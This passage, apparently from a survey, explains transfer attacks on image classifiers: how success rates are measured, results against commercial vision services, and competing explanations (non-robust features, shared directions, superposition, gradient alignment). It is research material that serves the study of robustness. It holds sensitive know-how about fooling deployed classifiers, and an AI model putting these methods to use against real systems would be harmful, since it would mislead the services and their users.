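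The transfer rate depends on the attack as much as on the pair of models. From copy A to copy B, the rate was 56% for the single step, 46% for many small steps, and 13% for many small steps towards the label to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability. That last attack was the strongest on the surrogate, causing it to misclassify more than 99% of the time.

### Choices that change the figure

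A larger budget raises the transfer rate even when the attack already works almost perfectly on the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 to 16, the number of inputs that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) argues that success rates alone are not a sound basis for comparison and proposes an evaluation centred on the size of the change to the image.

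The attacker's goal can make an even larger difference. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested many of the same attacks with both goals, using the classifier ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. The untargeted version of DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image slightly each time it computes a gradient, made VGG-16 misclassify 98.7% of images. The targeted version produced the intended label on only 20.7%, although it ran for 300 steps instead of 10. On ViT, a classifier with a quite different design, the figures were 59.8% and 7.2%.

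An attack's goal and the rule for scoring it are separate choices. Kurakin and colleagues' 13% comes from an attack that aimed for one specific label, but they counted any mistake by the target model as a success.

Inputs that a model already misreads can inflate a measure of transfer. Kurakin and colleagues also reported the target's error rate on all the altered images, including those that the surrogate had misread before the attack and those that had failed to fool it. For the attack with a transfer rate of 13%, this error rate was 32%. The target's existing errors explain most of the gap. Inception v3 misreads about 22% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. If it still misreads those after the attack, and also misreads 13% of the remaining 78%, the total is about 32%.

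The same effect probably appears in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which compares the target's answers with the correct labels over all images. One target, a classifier hardened by adversarial training, has a 39.7% error rate under one of the weakest attacks and a rate only a few points higher under many much stronger ones. Most targeted attacks make it give the intended label less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that it misclassifies nearly 40% of these images without any attack.

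Transfer rates are usually higher between similar models. In the same benchmark, an ordinary attack with ten small steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and ViT on 7.5%. But some targets are also easier to fool than others. Katzir and Elovici computed inputs on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. On average, these fooled other networks with the same design and training data 8% of the time. They fooled random forests, which combine many sequences of yes-or-no tests, 74% of the time.

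Scoring is harder still when the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels. Given a photo of a dog altered so that models identify it as a cat, a vision-language model might answer "a small furry animal on a sofa". A person or another model has to judge whether the attack succeeded, often by scoring how closely the answer matches the attacker's intended description. Suppose 60 of 100 answers score at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 25 score at least 0.5, and 5 score at least 0.9. The success rate is then 60%, 25% or 5%, depending on the threshold. A strict threshold can therefore make a seemingly powerful attack on a commercial model look weak.

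Some measures avoid a yes-or-no verdict. Gu and colleagues describe one that records how far the correct label falls in the target's ranking, which distinguishes a drop to second place from a drop to fiftieth. Another, by Liang and colleagues, compares two perturbations of the same image:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{\ell\big(f_T(x),\, f_T(x+\delta_S)\big)}{\ell\big(f_T(x),\, f_T(x+\delta_T)\big)}$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the target's output moves, $\delta_S$ is a perturbation computed on the surrogate, and $\delta_T$ is one computed on the target. A value of 0.2 means the transferred perturbation has a fifth of the effect that an attacker with full access could achieve.

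### Early results on handwritten digits

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow did much to establish the idea that attacks transfer widely. They tested neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST, training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Transfer rates were above 94% between logistic regression models and at least 49% between neural networks.

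Rates between different kinds of model varied much more. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial inputs computed on logistic regression. The neural network was the most resistant target, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source of the inputs.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They started with 100 images of digits, had the service label them, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then changed each image in a direction the surrogate was sensitive to, had the service label the new images, and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the set, so three rounds brought it to 800. The Amazon classifier mislabeled 96.19% of the adversarial inputs computed on the resulting logistic regression model, and the Google classifier mislabeled 88.94%.

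These rates are among the highest reported against commercial services, but the conditions favoured the attack. The researchers had created the Amazon classifier themselves by uploading the MNIST digits to the company's automated training service. It misclassified almost 8% of unaltered digits and turned out to use logistic regression, like the surrogate. The budget let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps out of 255, which is plainly visible. The surrogate was also trained on the target's answers, so the attack did not rely on transfer alone.

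### Commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image-recognition services that Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu had trained on their own data. They combined different surrogates and attack methods into 180 settings and applied each to 200 photographs for two tasks, recognising objects and classifying people as male or female. They left Google out of the second task because it did not offer that service. The budget was 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which left some faintly visible noise.

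The services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels differ from the surrogate's. Amazon's service labelled one photograph of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would count this answer as wrong, so Mao and colleagues compiled a list of acceptable answers for each object by hand. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, whose scores tend to be lower. They warn against using their results to rank the companies, because the lists and thresholds affect the comparison.

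The table shows the results for objects. The first two columns are averages over all the attack methods and the surrogates from the ResNet family.

| Service | Correct object missing from the answer | Surrogate's wrong label in the answer | Correct object missing, selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
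| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first because one answer may contain both the correct label and the wrong one.

For the last column, the researchers changed every value by the full 0.1, up or down at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. This crude method beat the average of the computed attacks on all four services. Selecting patterns that fool the surrogate may have helped, or any noise this strong may make photographs harder to recognise. A test with unselected noise would separate these explanations. Without one, it is unclear how much of the success against these services came from gradients.

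Mao and colleagues confirmed earlier laboratory findings that single-step attacks transfer better than attacks that take many small steps, and that attacks designed to produce a particular label transfer worse than attacks designed to cause any mistake. They found no support for earlier claims that the VGG family makes the best surrogates or that simpler surrogates are always better. The 16-layer VGG did better than both shallower and deeper versions. Liu and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but in the tests by Mao and colleagues, the surrogate's wrong label appeared in a small but clearly measurable share of answers.

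They also found that the total size of the perturbation mattered more than its largest single change. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered images had a correlation above 0.8 with the error rate, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change to any value. Two attacks with the same limit on how much each pixel can change can therefore have very different chances of transfer, if one changes every pixel by the full amount and the other stops as soon as it fools the surrogate.

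### Biased comparisons between attacks

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods to improve transfer, usually with evidence that each beats earlier ones. Wang and colleagues reran many of them on the same 1,000 images with the same surrogate, budget and targets. Several newer methods did worse than variance tuning, an older method that adjusts each step using gradients from nearby points. Variance tuning averaged 52.7%, while two of its successors, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%.

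Some claims about transfer are misleading because researchers compared attacks that transform the image during the computation only with attacks that don't, although the first group generally transfers better. Differences in computing time can also make comparisons misleading. Many recent methods compute gradients for multiple copies of an image at every step, so they need far more computation than the older methods they beat. Results also depend on which weights the classifiers use, because recent versions of the widely used ResNet classifiers are more robust than earlier ones with the same name.

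How researchers store the images can affect the result. An attack may change a pixel value from 100 to 103.4, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers, so the value becomes 103. Some researchers test the unrounded values, which no attacker could upload as a normal picture. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

Their averages are also inflated because they include the surrogate. The ordinary ten-step attack averages 27.7% over 13 models, but only 21.7% without the surrogate's 99.6%. The correction is smaller for the best methods. OPS, an attack that combines image transformations with random perturbations, reached 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on ViT. It is therefore no longer true that most inputs fail to transfer at this budget in untargeted attacks on ordinary image classifiers.

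### Whether an attacker can predict a single success

Katzir and Elovici argue that such averages overstate the danger, because some attackers can't risk failing. They give the example of a person who alters their appearance to get past an airport's face-recognition system. Even an 80% chance of success would be too low, since failure could mean arrest. Such an attacker needs to know whether one particular input will fool one particular system, and Katzir and Elovici conclude that this is practically impossible to predict without the target's weights.

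One experiment used a surrogate and 100 targets, all trained on MNIST with the same design and data but different random starting weights. Each of 1,000 digits was altered with 100 different perturbations. On average, an altered digit made 8% of the targets give a wrong label, and 2% give the same wrong label as the surrogate. In a similar experiment with 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, the averages were 36% and 23%.

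They then computed matching perturbations on two surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, and checked whether the results on the targets agreed. Agreement was 80% when transfer meant any wrong label and 82% when it meant the same wrong label, but most of this agreement came from inputs that never transferred. Without those inputs, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

The low agreement shows that the choice of surrogate matters, but success may still be predictable. Each surrogate produced a different perturbation, whereas an attacker wants to know what a particular perturbation will do. The attacker could test it on several other models before using it.

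Katzir and Elovici's own data suggest that such a test would often work, at least when the attacker knows the target's design and training data. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.18 across all inputs, but only 0.02 on average among perturbations of the same digit. An attacker could therefore learn a lot just by finding out which digits are easy to attack.

The average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.36, so the yes-or-no outcome for a random input and a random target has a variance of 0.36 × 0.64, or about 0.23. The success rates of individual inputs had a standard deviation of 0.45, and so a variance of about 0.20. Differences between inputs therefore account for almost nine-tenths of the total variance, which means that most inputs fooled either nearly all of the targets or nearly none. On MNIST, differences between inputs account for a little under half.

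The choice of attack also made success rarer. Katzir and Elovici used a method that leaves each input very close to the point where the surrogate changes its answer, so a small difference in the target model is enough to make the attack fail. Mao and colleagues found that the success rate on the commercial services rose steadily as the surrogate gave its wrong label a larger lead in probability over the next most likely label. Attacks also succeeded more often with photographs that the surrogate had misclassified before any alteration, though some of those may have been hard for the services to recognise anyway.

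Attackers can use such signs to choose what to send. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a method that generates many altered versions of a text, scores each by how well similar versions fool a group of surrogates, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Maho and colleagues use a few queries to the target to choose the best surrogate, because an attack built on a randomly chosen one can do much worse than an ordinary query attack.

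Predicting whether an altered input will transfer is much harder when the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the target is. When Katzir and Elovici tested the same altered digits on neural networks and random forests, the correlation between the two sets of success rates was only 0.24. Their conclusion therefore holds best for an attacker who has a single attempt against an unknown system, and matters less to one who can easily make repeated attempts.

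## Why an attack on one model can work on another

A perturbation computed on one linear model fools a second only if enough of its signs match those of the second model's weights. So when attacks transfer, separately trained models must be sensitive to some of the same small changes. The best-known explanation is that this shared sensitivity comes from the training data. Other explanations involve where models draw the boundaries between labels, or how they pack information into their internal representations.

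### The shared-feature argument

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture is as useful to a classifier as a visible tail or pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well.

For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

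$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model classify inputs, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose every photograph of a dog contains a fixed pattern that makes half of its values one step brighter and the other half one step darker, and every photograph of a cat contains the reverse. Nobody would see the pattern, but a model that adds it up over all 150,528 values in an image could tell the animals apart almost perfectly. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to two steps could turn the dog pattern into the cat pattern, and would mislead every model that relies on it.

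The argument about transfer runs as follows:

1. Models trained on similar data for the same task learn similar predictive patterns.
2. Some of these patterns are non-robust features.
3. Ordinary gradient attacks work largely by reversing such features.
4. A perturbation that reverses a feature therefore misleads every model that uses the feature in a similar way.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

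Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10 and chose a wrong label for every training image. They then altered each image until the classifier gave it that label, changing it by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance, or about 2.3 steps out of 255 for a typical colour value. They replaced the correct labels with the wrong ones and trained a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. To a person, every image in this training set looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "frog", and only the perturbation connects it with frogs.

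"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels. One version of the experiment used randomly chosen wrong labels for training, and the other used a fixed rule that labeled every dog a frog and every cat a deer. The paper repeated both versions with nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet animals |
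|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second could not have learned from them how to recognise real frogs.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that perturbations in the random-label version can also add faint robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. The fixed rule removes this explanation because robust features then point to the wrong answer, so a classifier that had learned from the visible animals would call a real dog a frog. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label required by the rule only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and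 colleagues computed the perturbations on a classifier hardened by adversarial training, the result reversed: 5.8% of labels were correct and 65.5% followed the rule.

To connect this with transfer, the researchers trained five different architectures on the fixed-rule images computed with the ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned to classify ordinary images from this set, the more often attacks computed on the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained classifiers of that architecture. The relationship also held for targeted attacks. Five architectures are few, and those that resemble a ResNet-50 could score high on both measures for several reasons. But the argument predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if perturbations contained nothing useful.

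### Adversarial inputs that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also do without shared features. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the model to attack, and ten more that differed only in their random starting weights. For an image with correct label $y$ and target label $t$, he minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

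The first term pushes the attacked model $f$ towards the wrong label, while the second keeps the other ten models on the correct label. A change that misleads all the models raises the second term, so the attack favours changes that only $f$ is sensitive to.

When each pixel value could change by at most 8 out of 255, these inputs fooled the attacked model 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used to compute them, they produced the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5 instead, they transferred 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary attack.

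Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with the fixed rule. A new classifier trained on images with ordinary perturbations, using the budget of 8, reached 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled images. A classifier trained on images with his own perturbations reached 2.5%, well below chance, because it had learned the rule from the visible objects and followed it on 75.9% of test images. The perturbations that did not transfer also did not help a new model classify real images correctly.

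A second experiment produced a vulnerability without any brittle pattern in the data. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the images. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the training data, but once it had memorised nearly all of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

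He also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can write a brittle function that agrees with it on all real images, so every data set contains non-robust features in the formal sense. The objection is sound, so the evidence that models learn such features has to come from the training experiments rather than the definition alone.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed that all adversarial inputs come from useful features. They argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link with transfer, since models also did not learn from the inputs that failed to transfer. When they added his data to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line. They also noted that the black and white images cause vulnerability only with wrong labels or memorisation.

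### How common each kind is

Both sides agree that both kinds of adversarial input exist. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends partly on how the attacker computes it, and we can't infer how vulnerable a model is to attacks computed on other models from how vulnerable it is to attacks computed from its own gradients. Better training might remove the vulnerabilities peculiar to individual models and still leave the ones they share.

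Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often an ordinary targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier produces each kind. They compared the average output of four other copies of the network before and after the perturbation. They scored the change on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as there typically is between two real images with the labels in question. Inputs that scored below 0.10, which hardly affected the other copies, made up 64.3% of successful inputs at a perturbation budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255, and 0.2% at 8/255.

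This helps explain why larger budgets raise the transfer rate even when the attack already succeeds on the surrogate. With a very small budget, the attacker often finds a quirk of one model, while larger changes mostly alter patterns that several models use. But an attack can shift another model's output without changing its label. Nakkiran's ordinary attack also had a budget of 8, but failed to produce the target label on a new network almost half the time.

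The scale measures the effect on other models, so it cannot prove that transferable inputs use real features of the data. Crawford and colleagues ran two independent checks. First, they repeated the mislabelled-training experiments and got accuracies of 33.4% with ordinary perturbations under the fixed rule and 7.8% with perturbations built not to transfer. Second, they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary adversarial inputs kept their target label 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the non-transferable ones went back to the correct label.

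### How far models share features

The claim that models learn similar patterns holds less well when they are trained by different methods. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted non-robust features from ordinary classifiers and trained models on the resulting images with methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, removing noise, and recognising two altered versions of the same picture. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used each model's representations, and compared it with the accuracy when the same method was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In the worst case, non-robust features preserved 31% of that accuracy and robust features 79%. Adversarial inputs made for a model trained by one method hardly transferred to models trained by another.

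Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a way of training and should not count as real features. For transfer, that tie to training matters more than whether they count as real features. Ilyas and colleagues' argument covers classifiers trained with labels on similar data, and there is little reason to extend it to models trained on a different task.

Classifiers hardened by adversarial training also share sensitivities. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer better between such classifiers than between ordinary ones, even when their architectures differ. Among hardened classifiers, projected gradient descent worked about as well as OPS, a more elaborate attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes the better transfer to a shared reliance on visible parts of objects. The patterns that let an attack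 transfer can therefore be visible to people. The two papers differ on how well these attacks work on ordinary classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* reports success against diverse targets, while *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports weak transfer outside the hardened group.

### Shared directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues studied the geometry of transfer by counting how many perpendicular directions lead from one image to an adversarial input. The more such directions each model has, the more likely two models are to share some.

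Their method looks for perpendicular directions that all point partly along the loss gradient. If each of $k$ such directions has a cosine of $\alpha$ with the gradient, then

$$k\,\alpha^2 \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

The limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. If 44 such directions are equally aligned with the gradient, each has a cosine of at most 0.15, so a small step along any of them raises the loss by at most 15% as much as an equal step along the gradient. An attacker can therefore use many directions only if this smaller increase in loss is enough for the attack to work.

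"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports an experiment on two fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, trained on MNIST. For each digit, an average of 44.28 directions of change fooled the surrogate, the network used to build the attack, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. This second number is the source of the often-repeated figure of about 25 shared dimensions, out of the 784 in a digit image. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%.

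The figure does not hold for all models. Two convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, had an average of 15.18 directions on the surrogate, of which 2.24 were shared with the target. The perturbations were also large, with a Euclidean size of 5, or about 46 steps out of 255 for a typical pixel. Still, random mixtures fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time, so the shared region was substantial. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the shared directions correspond to non-robust features that both models use.

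### Boundaries that lie close together

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one label to another. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image of a digit can move in a given direction before it reaches the boundary, and compared this distance between two models. They tested directions toward an adversarial input, toward the nearest real digit with a different label, and toward a random image. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the original digit in all three directions. This closeness is therefore a general result of learning the same task and is not specific to attacks.

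The decision boundaries of two ordinary neural networks were an average of 0.32 apart in the adversarial direction. An average digit had to move 1.64 to cross the surrogate's boundary, so on these averages a perturbation of about 1.96 would cross both. With an adversarially trained target, the gap grew to 0.63 and the total to 2.27, still far below the attack's limit of 5. Such a gap would help explain why attacks on commercial vision services succeeded more often when the surrogate misclassified the image by a wide margin.

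### When transfer must happen, and when it fails

Tramèr and colleagues also asked what the data must look like for transfer to follow. They considered perturbations that depend on the data alone. For a task with two labels, let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average images of the two classes. The attacker moves each image a distance ε towards the average of the other class:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, y\, \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}$$

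An accurate linear classifier usually has weights that point in a similar direction to $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so this shift lowers its score for the correct label. More complex models turn the image into a representation, then apply a linear classifier to that representation. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the shift will fool such a model on at least some inputs if two conditions hold. The final weights must point closely enough along the difference between the class averages in the representation, and shifting the image must change the representation enough along that difference and little in other directions.

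They tested the shift on handwritten 3s and 7s with a Euclidean size of 4, which left faint ghost digits in some images.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy after the shift | Shift carries over to the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

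For this task, any accurate linear classifier must share a vulnerability with any accurate quadratic classifier, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. The convolutional network did not meet the condition but still misread 24% of the digits. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

In one experiment, researchers changed two pixels at the centre of each digit to show that two accurate but vulnerable models need not share a weakness. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel reveals the label on its own, so a linear model can't use them. A quadratic model can multiply the two, and their product identifies the digit perfectly.

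Before this change, attacks transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, a standard gradient attack still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model, but neither attack worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine both changes to fool both models. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real data set behaves this way, but the example refutes the claim that attacks must transfer whenever two models are accurate and each is vulnerable.

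### More features than dimensions

A newer account concerns how models store what they learn. In this account, each feature that a model represents, such as the presence of fur, has a direction in the representation. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels using only 512 numbers, so it cannot give every label a direction at right angles to all the others. Some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

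Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe how the overlap helps an attacker. If the representation $h$ is a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ of length 1, then the model's reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one natural input, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that natural inputs rarely contain.

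A hypothetical model must store evidence for five kinds of object in two numbers. It gives each kind a direction, and the directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, in the order cat, dog, ship, truck, horse. The cosine of 72° is 0.31, so evidence for one kind also adds 0.31 times as much to the score of each neighboring kind. If an input contains 0.6 units of evidence for a cat and 0.5 for a dog, the model's score is 0.75 for "cat" and 0.69 for "dog", and it correctly answers "cat".

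The attacker now adds 0.1 units of evidence for a ship. The ship direction is 72° from "dog" but 144° from "cat" (cosine −0.81), so the reading for "dog" rises to 0.72 and the reading for "cat" falls to 0.67. The model outputs "dog", even though the attacker has not changed the evidence for either animal and the input still contains more evidence for a cat than for a dog.

A second model arranges the same objects in the order cat, dog, truck, horse, ship, which puts "ship" next to "cat". The same change now raises "cat" to 0.79 and lowers "dog" to 0.60, so the attack strengthens the correct answer. If the second model's circle were only a rotation of the first's, all the angles between features would be the same and the attack would work equally well. Stevinson and colleagues prove, for their simplified networks, that models whose feature directions differ only by a rotation or reflection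 have the same best attack directions.

They then trained small networks on artificial data with a similar structure. The perturbations found by gradient attacks closely matched those the theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

The researchers also varied which inputs tended to occur together, and measured how often attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when inputs occurred in linked pairs, and to 98% when links between all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

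The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers that had to pass their information through a narrow layer before choosing a label. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 labels, the overlaps between labels predicted an attack's effect on labels other than the original and the target with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The overlaps were similar in networks with different starting weights, as they must be for this account to explain transfer between real classifiers. But the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the artificial data.

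Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial inputs. Small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions were generally more vulnerable when they had more superposition, and adversarial training reduced it. They could not control superposition in a full-sized ResNet-18, so they trained a separate network to break its representations into features. This worked better on adversarially trained versions of the ResNet-18, which they take as a sign that those versions have less superposition.

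The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious because researchers have not ruled out other explanations for that indirect measure. Stevinson and colleagues likewise claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. With Nakkiran's black and white images, the vulnerability came from memorised wrong labels, which suggests that superposition is not the only cause.

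The newer account can accommodate the older one. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) presents evidence that adversarial training makes a model drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they interfere with each other less. The dropped features had interfered with others more than the retained ones did. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-training experiment similarly, proposing that perturbations contain interfering mixtures of features that are useful for real images.

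The accounts lead to different predictions about transfer. If brittleness is a property of patterns in the data, two models that use the same pattern should share the weakness. If it depends on how a model stores the pattern, they may not share it, because a feature can overlap with others in one model but not in another. For example, the networks trained on independent inputs learned the same task from the same kind of data with more than 95% accuracy, yet attacks almost never transferred between them.

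## Why an attack fits the model it was made on too closely

An attack usually has less effect on a new model than on the surrogate, even when both models have learned many of the same patterns. For small perturbations, the size of the drop depends on the angle between the two models' loss gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive this relationship in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* from the same linear approximation that underlies the gradient-sign method.

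### The angle between two gradients

Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target model for the same image. An attacker who may change the image by a Euclidean distance ε, and who can see only the surrogate, does best to move along the surrogate's gradient:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S}{\|g_S\|}$$

The target's loss then rises by approximately

$$\delta \cdot g_T = \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|\cos\varphi$$

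where φ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's weights, the attacker could raise its loss by $\varepsilon\,\|g_T\|$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the move to another model. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate that is very easy to fool has no advantage for that reason alone.

If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and the surviving share becomes

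$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\, g_{T,i}}{\sum_i |g_{T,i}|}$$

In the linear example with cats and dogs, every weight has the same size, so the two versions agree. Suppose a second model's weights match the first model's in sign for 55% of the 150,528 values. The cosine is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the perturbation that shifts the first model's score by 4.7 shifts the second's by only 0.47.

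For example, a photograph of a cat might score −1 on both models. After the attack, it scores 3.7 on the first model, which labels it "dog", and −0.53 on the second, which still labels it "cat". A budget of less than 2 steps out of 255 would have been enough to change the first model's label, but changing the second's takes about 17.

In the same example, the attack overfits to the surrogate by changing the 45% of values on which the models disagree. Those changes add 2.1 to the surrogate's score and take 2.1 off the target's, while the changes to the other values add 2.6 to both. If the attacker changed only the values on which the models agree, both scores would rise by 2.6 and both models would answer "dog". The attack would then have about half the effect on the surrogate and more than five times the effect on the target. But the attacker can't tell which values to leave alone without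 knowing the target's weights.

### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer. The first two come straight from the formula: the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to any small change, and the cosine between the gradients. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as its variance across surrogates trained on different samples of the same data:

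$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big]^2$$

If retraining the surrogate on new data greatly changes the loss around an image, a perturbation that maximises that loss probably exploits an accident of one training run.

They tested these factors on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on another 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. Each type of classifier came in a simple and a complex version, and the simple version usually had stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. As targets, the simple versions had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. As surrogates, they had less variable losses and produced attacks that transferred better, even when the researchers trained them on only a fifth of the data. However, attacks computed on simple surrogates needed larger changes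 to succeed.

The more closely two models' gradients aligned, as measured by their cosine, the closer the error rate from a transferred attack came to that from a direct attack. The cosine is quick to calculate because it doesn't require running an attack, but it does require the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

These comparisons only work between models of the same type. For example, the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Random forests have no gradients to measure, yet attacks made on most other models fooled them easily. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such extreme sensitivity may also explain why Katzir and Elovici found random forests so easy to fool.

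A second test used Android apps described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the app would still work. The main findings held, but random forests were much harder to fool because 30 changes were unlikely to affect all their trees.

### Large steps between nearly perpendicular gradients

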